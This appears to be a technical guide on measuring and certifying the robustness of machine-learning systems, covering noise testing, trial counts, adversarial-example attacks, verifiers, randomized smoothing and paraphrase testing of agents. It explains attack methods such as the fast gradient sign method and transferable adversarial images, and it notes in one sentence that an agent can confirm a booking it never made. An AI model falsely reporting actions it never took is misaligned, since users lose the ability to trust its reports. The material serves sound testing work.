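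The result also depends on the noise distribution. At the same nominal noise level of 0.08, the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* scored 76.19% with uniform noise and 61.88% with Gaussian noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that assessors rarely know the true distribution, and that a convenient choice can understate the risk. They propose reporting the lowest probabilistic robustness across a set of possible distributions. They estimate this minimum by training a noise generator to cause as many errors as possible within the permitted range.

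If the set includes every distribution and some perturbation causes a failure, then one distribution in the set puts all its probability on that perturbation, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness. An assessor must therefore still justify which distributions belong in the set, though a range is probably easier to defend than a single guess. The estimate may also be too high, because the generator may not find the most harmful distribution.

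### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is approximately 3/n. If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

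A few failures do not rule out the same conclusion, but they raise the number of trials needed.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,750 |

The bracket camera must keep at least 99% of its decisions unchanged for accepted brackets and, separately, for rejected ones, so the testers need at least 300 rejected brackets. Testing only ten rejected brackets and finding no flips would show only that the flip rate is below 26%.

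A good system can easily fail a test that uses the minimum number of trials. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers who expect a rate like that should plan a longer test and allow some failures.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. That would take 35 days for a computer running 1,000 trials per second and 95 years for a camera photographing one bracket per second.

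### Many variants of one input

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. A tester with 30 photographs could make 100 noisy variants of each and count 3,000 trials, but variants of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, each photograph either passes under all the noise or fails under all of it. The 3,000 trials then give no more information than 30, and a test with no failures shows a failure rate below about 10% instead of 0.1%.

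Real cases lie somewhere in between. With m variants of each of n photographs, and a correlation r between the outcomes for two variants of the same photograph, the effective number of trials is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 30 photographs, 100 variants of each and r = 0.5, this gives an effective sample size of 59. Even an unlimited number of variants would raise it only to 60. Testing one variant each of 3,000 photographs takes the same number of runs and provides far more evidence about the domain. If a test uses several variants per photograph, the tester can get a valid confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole photographs, each with all its variants.

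The photographs themselves may also be related, for instance if they show brackets from one batch. Scher and Trügler faced this problem with a model that predicts fog at the airport in Graz, Austria, from hourly weather data. Neighbouring hours are so similar that a random split would have put nearly identical cases in both the training and test data, so they assigned whole weeks to one or the other.

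Testing many variants of one input is the right choice when the question is about that input, such as whether one applicant would still be rejected if the form contained small errors. Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 variants per input in their simpler examples. They consider the method unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. That seems too pessimistic, because the sampling error of an estimated probability depends on the number of samples, not the number of dimensions. More dimensions do make it harder to describe the noise realistically and to find very rare failures.

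### Simulating rare failures

Multi-level splitting, which Wang and colleagues date to 1951, can estimate very small failure probabilities with far fewer runs. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the gap between a classifier's scores for the original label and the runner-up.

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 random perturbations of one photograph and keeps the 100 that come closest to changing the label. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 to produce 1,000 new perturbations. The tester rejects any change that leads farther from failure than the cutoff set by the 100, and otherwise accepts changes at rates that preserve the proportions of the original noise distribution. The closest 100 of the new perturbations set the next cutoff, and the process repeats. A perturbation within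 one cutoff has a one in ten chance of being within the next, so if a tenth of the perturbations in the ninth stage cause a failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If each new perturbation takes 20 small changes, the procedure needs about 160,000 runs instead of billions.

The estimate applies to one photograph, so the tester has to repeat the procedure on many others to learn about the domain. It can also miss failures that occur without warning, such as when a conditional statement switches formulas while the score still looks safe. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that methods of this kind offer no guarantee. An estimate of one in a billion depends on the extreme tail of the assumed noise distribution, and a month of field measurements provides almost no information about that tail.

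### Plotting results against the size of the change

Testing at one noise level doesn't show whether a system will fail at a slightly higher one. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, therefore plot what they call robustness curves. They add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs of a trained network, in steps from zero up to one standard deviation of each input. At each step, they repeat the test with fresh noise and take the 95th percentile of the network's average error across repetitions. The curve shows this value as a multiple of the error without noise.

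They did this for five datasets and fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results. They then rescaled the curves to the same height and calculated an index of relative robustness, where 1 is best. The index gives a surprising ranking when compared with the noise level at which the error doubles.

| Dataset | Noise at which the error doubles (in standard deviations) | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
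| US cancer death rate by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Breast tumours | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | More than 1 | 0.28 |

The network for cancer deaths ranks first on the index, although its error doubles with less noise than any other network's. This happens because the fitted curves are rescaled to the same height. The curve for cancer deaths levels off at about 240 times the original error, so an early doubling is barely visible after rescaling. The unscaled curves are much more useful for deciding how much noise a system can tolerate.

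A more basic problem with the cancer example is that its only input is the calendar year. The error doubles when the year is typically off by about six months, but nobody enters a year with an error like that. The correct death rate also changes with the year, and the test compares the prediction for the shifted year with the recorded rate for the original one, so a network that followed the true trend perfectly would score worse. The two smallest datasets have only 31 points each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on the same data used to train them. This makes the error without noise look small, and the error with noise look large relative to it.

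Adding noise to each input independently can also produce unrealistic combinations, even when each value is plausible on its own. The breast tumour data, for example, include both the radius and the area of cell nuclei. Adding separate noise to each produces nuclei that cannot exist, and the network's response to them may be only weakly related to its response to real measurement errors.

### Combined perturbations

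A system may tolerate fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Three kinds of perturbation at six levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations, and a fourth kind raises the number to 1,296.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, test only single perturbations and pairs, and predict the results for larger combinations. They argue that if perturbations acted independently, the accuracies could be multiplied. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate perturbations would give 50.4% under all three. But this rule counts the errors a model makes without perturbations several times. If a model is right 82% of the time and two perturbations have no effect, the rule predicts 67% accuracy under both, although the true figure is still 82%. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy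 without perturbations before multiplying would correct this.

Because perturbations often interact, TestifAI uses a more flexible method. For three kinds of perturbation, it runs the unperturbed test, the 15 tests with one perturbation and the 75 with two. It trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on these results to predict those of the 125 tests with all three. Arif and colleagues tried this on four vision tasks and one language task, and compared the predictions with the results of running every combination. The method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model, and the error in its aggregate estimates was below 7%. In the region where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, the largest error was 10.9 percentage points.

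Errors of that size are acceptable when searching for dangerous combinations, but not when deciding whether a system meets a 99% threshold. It would be sensible to use the method to predict the results for the full set, then run the combinations with the worst predictions and those most common in the field.

The order of the perturbations can matter too. A camera's sensor adds noise after the lens has blurred the image, so a test that adds noise before blurring the image will smooth away much of the noise.

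### Weak groups, late thresholds and changed answers

An average can hide inputs on which the system is very fragile. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* had an average probabilistic robustness of 97.64% at the lowest noise level, but about 10% of the images were below 99%, and about 5% were below 90%. The medical study gives only averages over nine tissue types, including fat and tumour, although a pathologist would care much more about a missed tumour than about mislabelled fat.

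Testers can report each important group separately, but every group then needs its own sample. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each of nine tissue types takes at least 27,000 independent images. If testers examine 20 equally robust groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval will miss the true value, so a group that looks weak is worth testing again on new images.

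Testers must also set thresholds for robustness curves in advance. After looking at all five of their curves, Levene and Harris recommend a doubling of the error as the limit for two datasets and the point where the curve begins to bend upwards for the other three. Choosing limits after seeing the results is reasonable in exploratory work, but not in an assessment. Repeating a failed test has much the same effect as moving the threshold afterwards. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but if the supplier may run the test 14 times, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 51%.

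Strong or combined perturbations can also destroy the information that makes an answer correct. Arif and colleagues tried to screen out such images with an automatic score of how far a set of images departs from the originals. In one of their tasks, a person could still identify some images, but nobody could identify others with the same score. Automatic screening may help find suspicious cases, but people have to look at the images.

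Reviewers should check a random sample of all pairs, not only those where the decision changed, and should do so without knowing the system's output. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 decisions change, and that the correct answer really did change in 30 of those 40 pairs. A tester who checks only those pairs will report 10 failures. But if the correct answer also changed in 50 of the other 960 pairs, the system should have changed those decisions too, and the true number of failures is 60.

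## Finding the worst small change, or proving there is none

Random trials can show that a system rarely fails, but they are a poor way to find the most harmful change in a perturbation set. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and accepts the item if the score is positive. Each input may change by 0.01 in either direction, which moves the score by 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of these effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If every input moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1.

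An item with a score of 0.5 will therefore pass any realistic number of random trials, although the worst change lowers its score to −0.5. A random change has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of shifting the score by even 0.1. The random and worst changes each have a largest single change of 0.01 and a Euclidean length of 1, so they differ only in direction. With n inputs and weights of equal size, the worst direction shifts the score √n times as far as a typical one. For a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values, that factor is about 390.

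*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for a harmful input change when the score is linear. If the score is s and the absolute values of the weights add up to W, moving each input by 2|s|/W in its harmful direction turns s into −s. Here W is 100, so changes of 0.01 turn a score of 0.5 into −0.5, and changes of 0.005 bring it to zero.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

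In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that image classifiers have worst cases of this kind. For a given photograph, they looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum was too hard, so they used an optimiser that balanced keeping the change small against raising the network's score for the wrong label.

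They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average change per pixel was less than two grey levels out of 255. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

One small network that classifies handwritten digits misclassified every training image after changes chosen to cause errors, which averaged 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images.

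The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on entirely different images. The small digit network misread 20% of the images altered to fool a slightly larger one. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target system, because altered images found using a similar network can also fool the target.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable pockets of the input space. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the simpler explanation that many small effects add up, as in the classifier with 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size m, changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from nearly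 linear parts because such networks are easier to train.

This explanation led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's training error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A more complex digit network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that a change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, could alter the label a network gave to a photograph.

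The success of a linear attack is good evidence that near-linear behaviour is at least part of the cause. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also cites later work that found adversarial examples in dense regions, which counts against the idea that they lie in isolated pockets. A third explanation is that networks learn features that really predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can alter. This is compatible with the linear explanation, since a classifier can add up thousands of such features.

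### Searching with gradients

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so it can overshoot or stop short when the network bends. Most later methods take many small steps. In outline, a search works as follows:

1. Choose a number that measures how close the system is to failing, such as the gap between the scores of the correct label and the next best one.
2. Calculate the gradient of that number with respect to the input.
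3. Move the input a short way in the direction that narrows the gap.
4. If the input has left the perturbation set, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat, and then start again from several other points in the set.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the idea. Let

f(x, y) = max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y),

and suppose the system accepts an item when f is positive. At the nominal input (1, 0.5), f is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Near that point f equals 2y, so the gradient is 0 for x and 2 for y, and the search lowers y. If each input may change by 0.3, y can fall to 0.2, which brings f down to 0.4. The item is still accepted, and the search has found no failure.

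Gradient search can get stuck where the output is flat. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before the network receives it. For almost every input, a very small change now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search does not move. The network may be nearly as fragile as before, because larger permitted changes can still alter the rounded values. A tester can often avoid this problem by searching on a copy without the rounding, then testing the changes it finds on the real system.

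### Minimum-distance search

This kind of search needs a size limit set in advance. The alternative is to look for the smallest change that causes a failure. For the two-input network, that change has size 0.5, measured by the larger of the changes to the two inputs, because f stays positive until y reaches 0.

Doing this for many inputs gives a robustness–perturbation curve. For each size ε, the curve shows the share of inputs that the system labels correctly and whose smallest harmful change is larger than ε:

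ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with minimum distance above ε) / (number of inputs).

An input the system already gets wrong has a distance of 0. If five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy is 80% with no change, 60% at ε = 0.25 and 40% at ε = 0.4. Plotting these values against ε gives a curve of accuracy under the worst change found, whereas Levene and Harris plotted average error under random noise.

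A search may miss the smallest harmful change, so the distance it finds is either the true minimum or an overestimate. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and more searching can lower it but never raise it.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for 30 image classifiers already trained to resist attack, 20 for the small CIFAR-10 images and ten for ImageNet photographs. They tested each classifier on 1,000 images and used four distances: the number of changed values, the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance and the largest single change.

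No search algorithm is best on every image, so they combined seven and kept the smallest harmful change that any of them found. To reduce computation, they also built combinations limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image. The selection procedure starts with no passes and repeatedly adds them to whichever algorithm improves the result most per pass. They chose the combinations using 17 of the classifiers and tested them on the other 13.

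They compared the results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A widely used public ranking runs AutoAttack at one perturbation size for each distance. The table shows the number of test classifiers, out of 13, on which the largest combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Distance | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's standard size |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 13 | 10 |
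| Euclidean distance | 12 | 13 |
| Largest single change | 10 | 5 |

At the standard Euclidean size of 3.0, one ImageNet classifier kept 20.3% of the images correct under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the new combination, so AutoAttack missed a harmful change on at least 48 of the 1,000 images. When size was measured by the largest single change, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its standard size and needed fewer passes. The whole-curve comparison also requires some caution, because many of the differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, and the researchers ran AutoAttack at ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines, which may make it look a little weaker than it is.

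The curves give a stronger reason to stop ranking classifiers at a single size. At a Euclidean size of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 70.3% of the images correctly and another 58.9%, but the second did better at larger sizes. Across a range of Euclidean sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers in AutoAttack's ranking moved by at least five places.

The choice of distance matters just as much. The classifier that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under a limit on the change to any single colour value still classified 66.7% of images correctly when every value could change by up to 8 levels. Its accuracy was only 7.8% when the limit applied to the sum of the changes, which could reach 12 times the full range of one value and be concentrated anywhere in the image.

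Scionis and colleagues suggest that a tester can reject a new classifier early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, because further searching would only lower the new classifier's curve. The new classifier would therefore score worse under the 12,000-pass test, but it could still be more robust, since a better search might also lower the established classifier's curve.

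### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that no permitted change alters the decision. To confirm a failure, a tester runs the altered input through the real system, checks that the change is within the perturbation set, and asks a person whether the correct answer is still the same. If a search finds no failure, the claim may be true or the search may be too weak.

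Weak searches have misled researchers many times. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. Scionis and colleagues used only algorithms that follow gradients, which would also overestimate the robustness of defences that flatten the gradient. The study's scores compare each combination with the best result from the seven algorithms, but the true worst case may be lower still.

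A simple search can miss many counterexamples that other programs find. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest between programs that try to prove or disprove claims about networks. One benchmark contains 60 claims, many with counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient search. A baseline program that uses standard gradient search found none of these counterexamples, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. The winner's team had proposed the benchmark, but the runner-up also found 39. Failures may be easier to find in ordinary networks, but a tester can't tell from the search alone whether that is true of a given network.

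### Bounds that cover every change

A proof has to cover all the permitted changes, including those that nobody tries. The simplest method is to replace each number with an interval that contains all its possible values and carry the intervals through the calculation. For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), with changes of up to 0.1:

- x is in [0.9, 1.1] and y is in [0.4, 0.6];
- x + y is in [1.3, 1.7] and x − y is in [0.3, 0.7];
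- both are positive, so max(0, ·) leaves them as they are;
- f is in [1.3 − 0.7, 1.7 − 0.3] = [0.6, 1.4].

Every value in the final interval is positive, which proves that no change of up to 0.1 alters the decision. The calculation takes little more work than running the network twice.

With changes of up to 0.3, x + y is in [0.9, 2.1] and x − y is in [−0.1, 1.1]. Replacing negative values with zero turns the second interval into [0, 1.1], so f is in [0.9 − 1.1, 2.1 − 0] = [−0.2, 2.1]. This interval includes negative values, so it neither rules out a failure nor proves that one exists. The lower limit combines the smallest x + y, which needs x = 0.7, with the largest x − y, which needs x = 1.3, and x cannot have both values at once.

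Splitting the problem into two cases removes this error. If x is at least y, both terms are active and f = (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is at least 0.4. If x is below y, the second term is zero and f = x + y, which is at least 0.9. Since f is positive in both cases, the decision is stable for changes of up to 0.3. The gradient search found an input where f is exactly 0.4, so this lower bound is the true minimum.

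Intervals alone can prove this network stable only for changes below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5. Multiplying the layers' norms would give the same limit here. In deep networks, intervals usually get looser with each layer.

### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. A ReLU unit, which computes max(0, z), is easy to handle if z is always positive or always negative over the perturbation set. If z can have either sign, the method encloses the bent function between straight lines. In the example, z = x − y runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and over that range max(0, z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

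max(0, z) ≤ 1.1(z + 0.1)/1.2 ≈ 0.917z + 0.092.

Substituting this into f gives

f ≥ (x + y) − 0.917(x − y) − 0.092 = 0.083x + 1.917y − 0.092.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, where it is 0.35. This proves that f is positive without splitting into cases, and the bound is close to the true minimum of 0.4. It is tighter than the interval bound of −0.2 because most of the x in one term cancels the x in the other. Current verifiers also adjust the slopes of some of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

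When the best lines are too loose, a verifier uses branch-and-bound. It picks a unit whose input can have either sign and considers the two signs separately, as in the two-case proof. It calculates new bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved safe, and splits the others again. The process ends when no cases remain, when it finds a real counterexample, or when time runs out. With 30 such units there could be more than a billion combinations of signs, so success depends on bounds tight enough to eliminate most cases early.

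Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which settle every question given enough time, from conservative ones, which either prove a claim or give no answer. Linear relaxation alone is conservative, but branch-and-bound can make it exact for ReLU networks. Branch-and-bound helped on one of the 2026 benchmarks, which includes networks that its designers rewrote so that more units could have either sign, without changing what the networks compute. The baseline program, which uses linear relaxation without branch-and-bound, proved 28 claims, while the winner proved 96 and refuted the other 24.

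### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 16 main benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition grew to 24 in 2026. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in those benchmarks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The practical significance of this result depends on the sizes of the networks and the input changes.

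| Network | Parameters | Changes covered | Proved | Refuted | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Boxes around the numerical codes of reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five input values | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1 level out of 255 in every colour value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
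| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| VGG16, for photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The four programs that proved any of the VGG16 claims each proved at least 15, so those claims were probably among the easier ones. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines. The winner's team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had also removed most of the images for which the claim was easy to prove or refute, so the success rate over all images would be different.

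The proofs often cover much smaller changes than those that occur in use. A camera on a factory line or a robot will move by far more than 0.01 mm. The proof for the sentence classifier covers only the small network at the end. A separate language model turns the sentences into numbers, and the numbers for a new paraphrase could fall outside the box that the proof covers.

Certified accuracy shows the current limits more clearly. It is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

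| Images and change per colour value | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The unresolved images make some comparisons uncertain. In the first row, the share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many of the unresolved ones are robust. For the wider network the range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be more robust even though the verifier proved a smaller share of its images robust.

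Certified accuracy is also far below the accuracy measured by search. With changes of 8 levels, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the study by Scionis and colleagues still labelled 67.9% of its images correctly under the strongest search, compared with a certified accuracy of 35.5% for a different network. Part of the difference arises because training for provability greatly lowers ordinary accuracy. But a buyer currently has to choose between a higher accuracy that a better attack might reduce and a lower one that holds against every attack within the limit.

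Language models are even harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its choice of next word piece stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method uses a safety multiplier to allow for errors in its approximation. With a multiplier of 2, random sampling and gradient search found no false guarantees in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the method certified 40% of inputs at a change of 0.002, compared with 54% with a multiplier of 1.5. A multiplier chosen because tests found no false guarantees gives a well-tested estimate, which is weaker than a proof.

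Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from one program and 58 from another as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it in two months.

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof can be shown false only if someone finds a failure. One program reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer claims, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known failures, so testing on it may not show whether those extra proofs are valid. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

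Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs with limited precision. Because of rounding, a proof of robustness and a working counterexample can both appear correct when an output is extremely close to the decision boundary. A cautious engineer would require the score to stay above zero by more than the possible rounding error.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from an existing one, f, without analysing the network's internal structure. To classify an input, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most common label. The noise is usually much larger than the changes the guarantee covers.

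Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label of g stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

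The proof is based on the most vulnerable classifier with these probabilities. With two labels, this classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the change. Before the change, 99% of the noisy copies are on the correct side, so the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. A change of that length moves the centre of the noise onto the boundary and ties the vote. Every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well. The formula gives the largest radius that the two probabilities alone can guarantee.

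A radius of 1.16 can include changes that matter. For an image with values from 0 to 1, adding the bracket crack described earlier changes the image by a distance of only about 0.39.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certifies g but installs the original network because it is faster has no guarantee. The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, because testers have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to identify the likely label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower limit for p_A. If 99,000 of those copies received the label, the certified radius would be about 1.14, slightly below 1.16. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we might expect up to one false certificate in 1,000.

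Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius without changing σ would take hundreds of trillions of copies. Increasing σ takes far less computation, but f then has to recognise noisier images. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Euclidean radius | σ | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
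|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

In 2019, no other method with a guarantee had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, but classifying it with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the vote was too close on 12% of images and the system gave no answer, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker could also aim for close votes to make this happen much more often, which matters if a person has to handle every unanswered case.

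Newer methods are designed to need less sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% when the changes add up to at most 0.5, and 81.0% when they add up to at most 3.0. The best earlier methods in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method calculates the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, so its results depend on the accuracy of that approximation as well as on chance. Certified accuracy falls surprisingly little when the limit grows sixfold, and an assessor should check the approximation before treating these numbers as equivalent to the older guarantees.

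Smoothing can also cover changes other than added noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions to rotations, translations and changes that affect only a few values. It also cites a finding that smoothing shifts the boundaries between classes and can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Testers would therefore need to remeasure how many cracked brackets a smoothed version of the bracket camera rejects before using it.

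## Testing language models and agents with equivalent inputs

The size of a change to text is a poor guide to its importance, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which share only the word "my" but mean the same thing.

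Testers therefore use equivalent inputs instead of nearby ones. Two inputs are equivalent for a task if they call for the same result. Testers also have to decide which results count as the same, especially for agents, which are programs in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. An agent can word a booking confirmation in many ways, and can confirm a booking it never made. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, compares the end state of each run, such as the contents of a database, instead of the text.

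### The test procedure

A test with equivalent inputs has five steps:

1. Write several versions of each task. These can be paraphrases of the instruction, changes of format (such as options numbered 1 to 4 instead of lettered A to D) or changes to the tool interface (such as a renamed field or a different date format).
2. Ask people who have not seen the system's outputs whether each version calls for the same result as the original, and discard those that do not.
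3. Run the original several times without changing it, to find out how much the outcome varies anyway.
4. Run each new version equally often, keeping everything else the same.
5. Compare the versions task by task, and subtract the variation found in step 3.

In an agent, "everything else" includes the model, standing instructions, tools and workflow. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence supports a claim only about the exact configuration tested. If any part of that configuration changes, testers have to repeat the affected tests.

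Testers may be tempted to skip the second step because a language model can produce thousands of paraphrases in minutes, and people take much longer to check them. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep all the information when it wrote their paraphrases. They then removed stray formatting and any version shorter than ten characters. These steps would not catch a change of meaning, and their published examples contain two such changes.

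In one example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either and only needs to look up the population. In the other, a customer booking a flight has three checked bags, but a paraphrase says only that the customer will bring three bags. An agent that books no checked bags would fail the task, even though it might have understood the paraphrased request. This paraphrase comes from a setting that is not part of the main results. Paraphrasing errors like these can make an agent look either more or less robust than it is.

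Changes to tool interfaces also need to be checked for equivalence. Rewriting the date 2026-05-06 in the American style gives 05/06/2026, which a British reader would read as 5 June. Unless something else in the interface indicates which convention applies, the two versions are not equivalent.

### Variation between identical runs

A language model can give different answers to the same input, partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed this, which should make the model always pick the most likely word, but outcomes still varied between runs. They attribute this to how servers process requests. A server groups requests into batches whose size depends on traffic, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. If the rounding changes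 one word, everything the agent does afterwards may change too, through the feedback described earlier.

A tester who runs each task once in its original wording and once as a paraphrase will therefore see some outcomes change even if the paraphrase has no effect. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p under the original wording and q under the paraphrase. One run of each gives different outcomes with probability

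p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the paraphrase differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the expression above leaves (p − q)², the part due to the wording.

If p and q are both 0.8, for example, the outcomes will differ 32% of the time, entirely because of ordinary variation. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, they will differ 34% of the time, with 30 percentage points due to ordinary variation and 4 due to the paraphrase. Testers should do this subtraction with counts of disagreeing pairs of runs, because estimating p and q from five runs each and squaring the difference would give 0.064 on average, instead of zero, when both are really 0.8.

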